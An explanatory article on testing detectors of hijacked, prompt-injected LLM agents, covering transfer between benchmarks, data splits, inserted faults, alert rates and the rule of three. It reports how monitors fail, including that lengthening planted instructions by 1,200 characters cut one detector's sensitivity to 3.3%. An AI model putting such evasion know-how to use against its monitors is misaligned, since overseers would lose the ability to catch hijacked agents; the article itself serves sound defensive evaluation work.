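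A detector may need a new threshold when its tools and tasks change, even if it still ranks sessions well. One detector converts the text of each step into an embedding and has no untrained input for new tools. It kept an AUROC of at least 0.904 on every new kind of work, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to as much as 10.6%, and its sensitivity fell to 34.5% on banking.

These results come from an extreme case, synthetic sessions in which different kinds of work share no tools. When the researchers left out one group of tasks at a time from a collection of real agents' runs, the combined detector didn't consistently do worse than the behaviour detector. The trained detectors also learned from labelled attacks, so an anomaly detector that learns only from normal cases may respond differently to new tools. However, the activation detectors' false alarms on unfamiliar harmless work suggest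 that it would have similar trouble.

### Transfer to another benchmark

The real runs come from AgentDojo, in which five language models carried out tasks in an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. The test used 2,294 runs in which an attack succeeded and 392 runs without an attack.

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, and the combined detector flagged 22.4% of normal runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones. When the researchers trained the same kinds of detector on other AgentDojo tasks, the AUROCs were between 0.741 and 0.996. The runs therefore contain information that separates normal runs from hijacked ones, but training on AgentDrift didn't teach the detectors to use it.

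The text detector had instead learned wording specific to each dataset. In AgentDrift's training data, the word "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless sessions but only 5% of attacked ones, apparently because the program that generated the data used a different template for each category. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no normal run. A rule that only searches for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998 there. But the phrases also appear in 94.7% of the runs in which the agent ignored the attack, so the rule detects attempted hijacks, whether or not they succeed.

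AlignmentCheck did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that checking whether an action serves the user's request may come closer to testing for hijacking itself, though their experiment can't prove this. Meta had also evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may somewhat overstate how well it transfers.

AlignmentCheck's alarms were still mostly false. With Llama, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of normal ones, which gives a precision of 0.096 at a prevalence of 2%. With Claude, it flagged only 3.8% of normal runs, and precision rose to 0.32. That estimate is much better, but it rests on about 15 false alarms, and its 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 0.59. The Claude version's precision was only 0.054 on AgentDrift, so the better result may not hold elsewhere.

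The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a hijacked session. Since all four changed at once, the experiment can't show which difference caused the trained detectors to fail. It also covers only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction.

### Splitting the data by time and by tool

Operators can run a similar test on their own detector and traffic. The usual method is to set aside a random sample of sessions, but this sample contains the same tasks, tools and weeks as the training data.

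Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much higher detectors of malicious prompts score when their training and test prompts come from the same datasets. He combined 18 datasets, 11 of which were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. With random splits, a detector based on Llama 3.1 8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.912. Across the four main models, the difference was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points.

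Splitting by task can have a similar effect. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained a detector on the names of an agent's tools and a few other simple measurements. Its AUROC was 0.898 with random splits but 0.640 when no task appeared in both training and testing. But in Abbasi and colleagues' data, a detector based on tool counts did about as well on unseen tasks as on familiar ones, because all the tasks of one kind shared the same tools. A task split tests the detector on new tools only if the unseen tasks use different ones, so it's better to leave whole tools out of training deliberately. *ShieldNet* (2026) goes further and leaves out several categories of tool server and several attack techniques.

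The test sessions should also come after the training sessions, because attacks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues trained a detector of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) on one month of data. When they left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it every week on labels it had produced itself kept it accurate while the attacks changed slowly, but this method fails on completely new kinds of attack. The timing was partly simulated, because the researchers drew many of each day's attacks at random, weighted by their popularity on a website that day.

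For the mail agent, an operator could calibrate the detector on data from January to April and test it on data from May and June. If the detector updates its baseline in use, the test must replay May and June in order and let the baseline update. The threshold should stay as it was at the end of April unless the real monitor would have changed it. The operator could then repeat the test with some tools removed from the training data, or with the names of half the tools hidden, and report the tool coverage with each result.

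### Inserting faults and unusual harmless cases

Real traffic may contain few known faults, so the operator has to insert some. They should include sudden faults, such as an extra tool call in every session from a certain point on, and gradual ones, such as notes that become slightly less accurate each day. The gradual faults need to last several times as long as the rolling window, or the test will end before the baseline has had time to absorb them. For each fault, the operator records whether the monitor raised an alarm and, if so, how long it took.

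This test can easily overstate how well a monitor detects a fault. If the monitor's false-alarm rate is 0.3% per session and a gradual fault lasts for 600 sessions, there is an 84% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.997⁶⁰⁰), assuming false alarms are independent. A monitor that doesn't respond to the fault would therefore appear to catch it most of the time. Replaying the same sessions without the fault shows how many alarms would have happened anyway.

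Some inserted attacks should also vary the features an attacker controls, such as the length of the text. In AgentDrift, attacked sessions tended to have short tool outputs. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the combined detector's sensitivity fell from 77.1% to 3.3% and the sequence detector's from 68.2% to zero. They didn't check whether the longer instructions would still have fooled an agent. But the main tests included only attackers who didn't try to avoid detection, so the measured sensitivities are probably too high for attackers who know how the monitor works.

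The test also needs hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that look odd. For a mail agent, these could include a new customer's first week, a legitimate search of the whole mailbox, or a security newsletter that quotes an attack. The operator should report the false-alarm rate on these sessions separately, because the test's designer chooses how many to include and their share may not match real traffic.

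Before testing a detector, an operator needs to decide how to count alarms on failed attacks, in which an agent reads a planted instruction but ignores it. Such an alarm is correct if the operator wants to know about every attempt, but false if the operator is looking only for hijacked agents. AlignmentCheck flagged 21.2% of the failed attacks in AgentDojo when it used Llama and 6.3% when it used Claude. The text detector trained on AgentDojo flagged 30.8%.

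### Alerts per thousand sessions

The number of alerts per 1,000 sessions is 1,000 × (πS + (1 − π)F). If a company has 1,000 sessions a day and each alert takes ten minutes to review, reviewing the combined detector's 203 alerts would take about 34 hours a day, and reviewing the sequence detector's 58 would take nearly 10.

The operator can count alerts without knowing which are true, but calculating precision requires an estimate of the prevalence, which is usually uncertain. It's therefore sensible to report precision at several prevalences. The combined detector's precision is 0.04 at a prevalence of 1%, 0.08 at 2%, 0.17 at 5% and 0.31 at 10%.

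Both figures should be reported for each context. Suppose a company has 900 coding sessions and 100 mail sessions a day, with false-alarm rates of 1% and 11%. The overall false-alarm rate is 2%. If attacks make up 2% of each kind of session and the detector catches 80% of them, overall precision is 0.45, but precision is 0.62 for coding and only 0.13 for mail. Most mail alerts will therefore be false, and reviewers may start to ignore them.

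### When a test finds no false alarms

A detector may raise no false alarms in a test simply because the test was small. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance that n independent normal cases raise no alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

If a detector raises no false alarms on n normal cases, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. This rule of three comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the bound p. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who reported that an operation had no complications.

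The text detector flagged none of AgentDrift's 825 normal test sessions. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be 3/825, or 0.36%, which would lower its precision at 2% prevalence from 1 to about 0.81. (Abbasi and colleagues used a slightly more cautious bound and got 0.77.)

The difference matters more when anomalies are rarer. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) discusses a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. With no false positives among 13,000 people, the estimated precision is 100%. A single false positive would reduce it to 4.9%. By the rule of three, the false positive rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000, which would make the precision 1.7%.

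To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 normal cases without a false alarm in each context. Twenty contexts would need 60,000. These cases must be separate from the 999 or more that a conformal threshold at that rate requires, and somebody has to check that they are normal. They should also come from many customers, because the 3,000 figure assumes independent cases.

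A good detector can easily fail this test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.03%, well below the limit, it has only a 41% chance of producing no false alarms in 3,000 cases. With 10,000 cases, the operator can allow up to 4 false alarms and keep the 95% upper bound below 0.1%, and the same detector would pass 82% of the time. As with any ordinary confidence bound, the operator should choose the number of cases before the test starts.

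The same rule applies to missed faults. A monitor that catches all 30 inserted faults could still miss about 10% of faults of that kind, and the test doesn't measure how often it misses other kinds.
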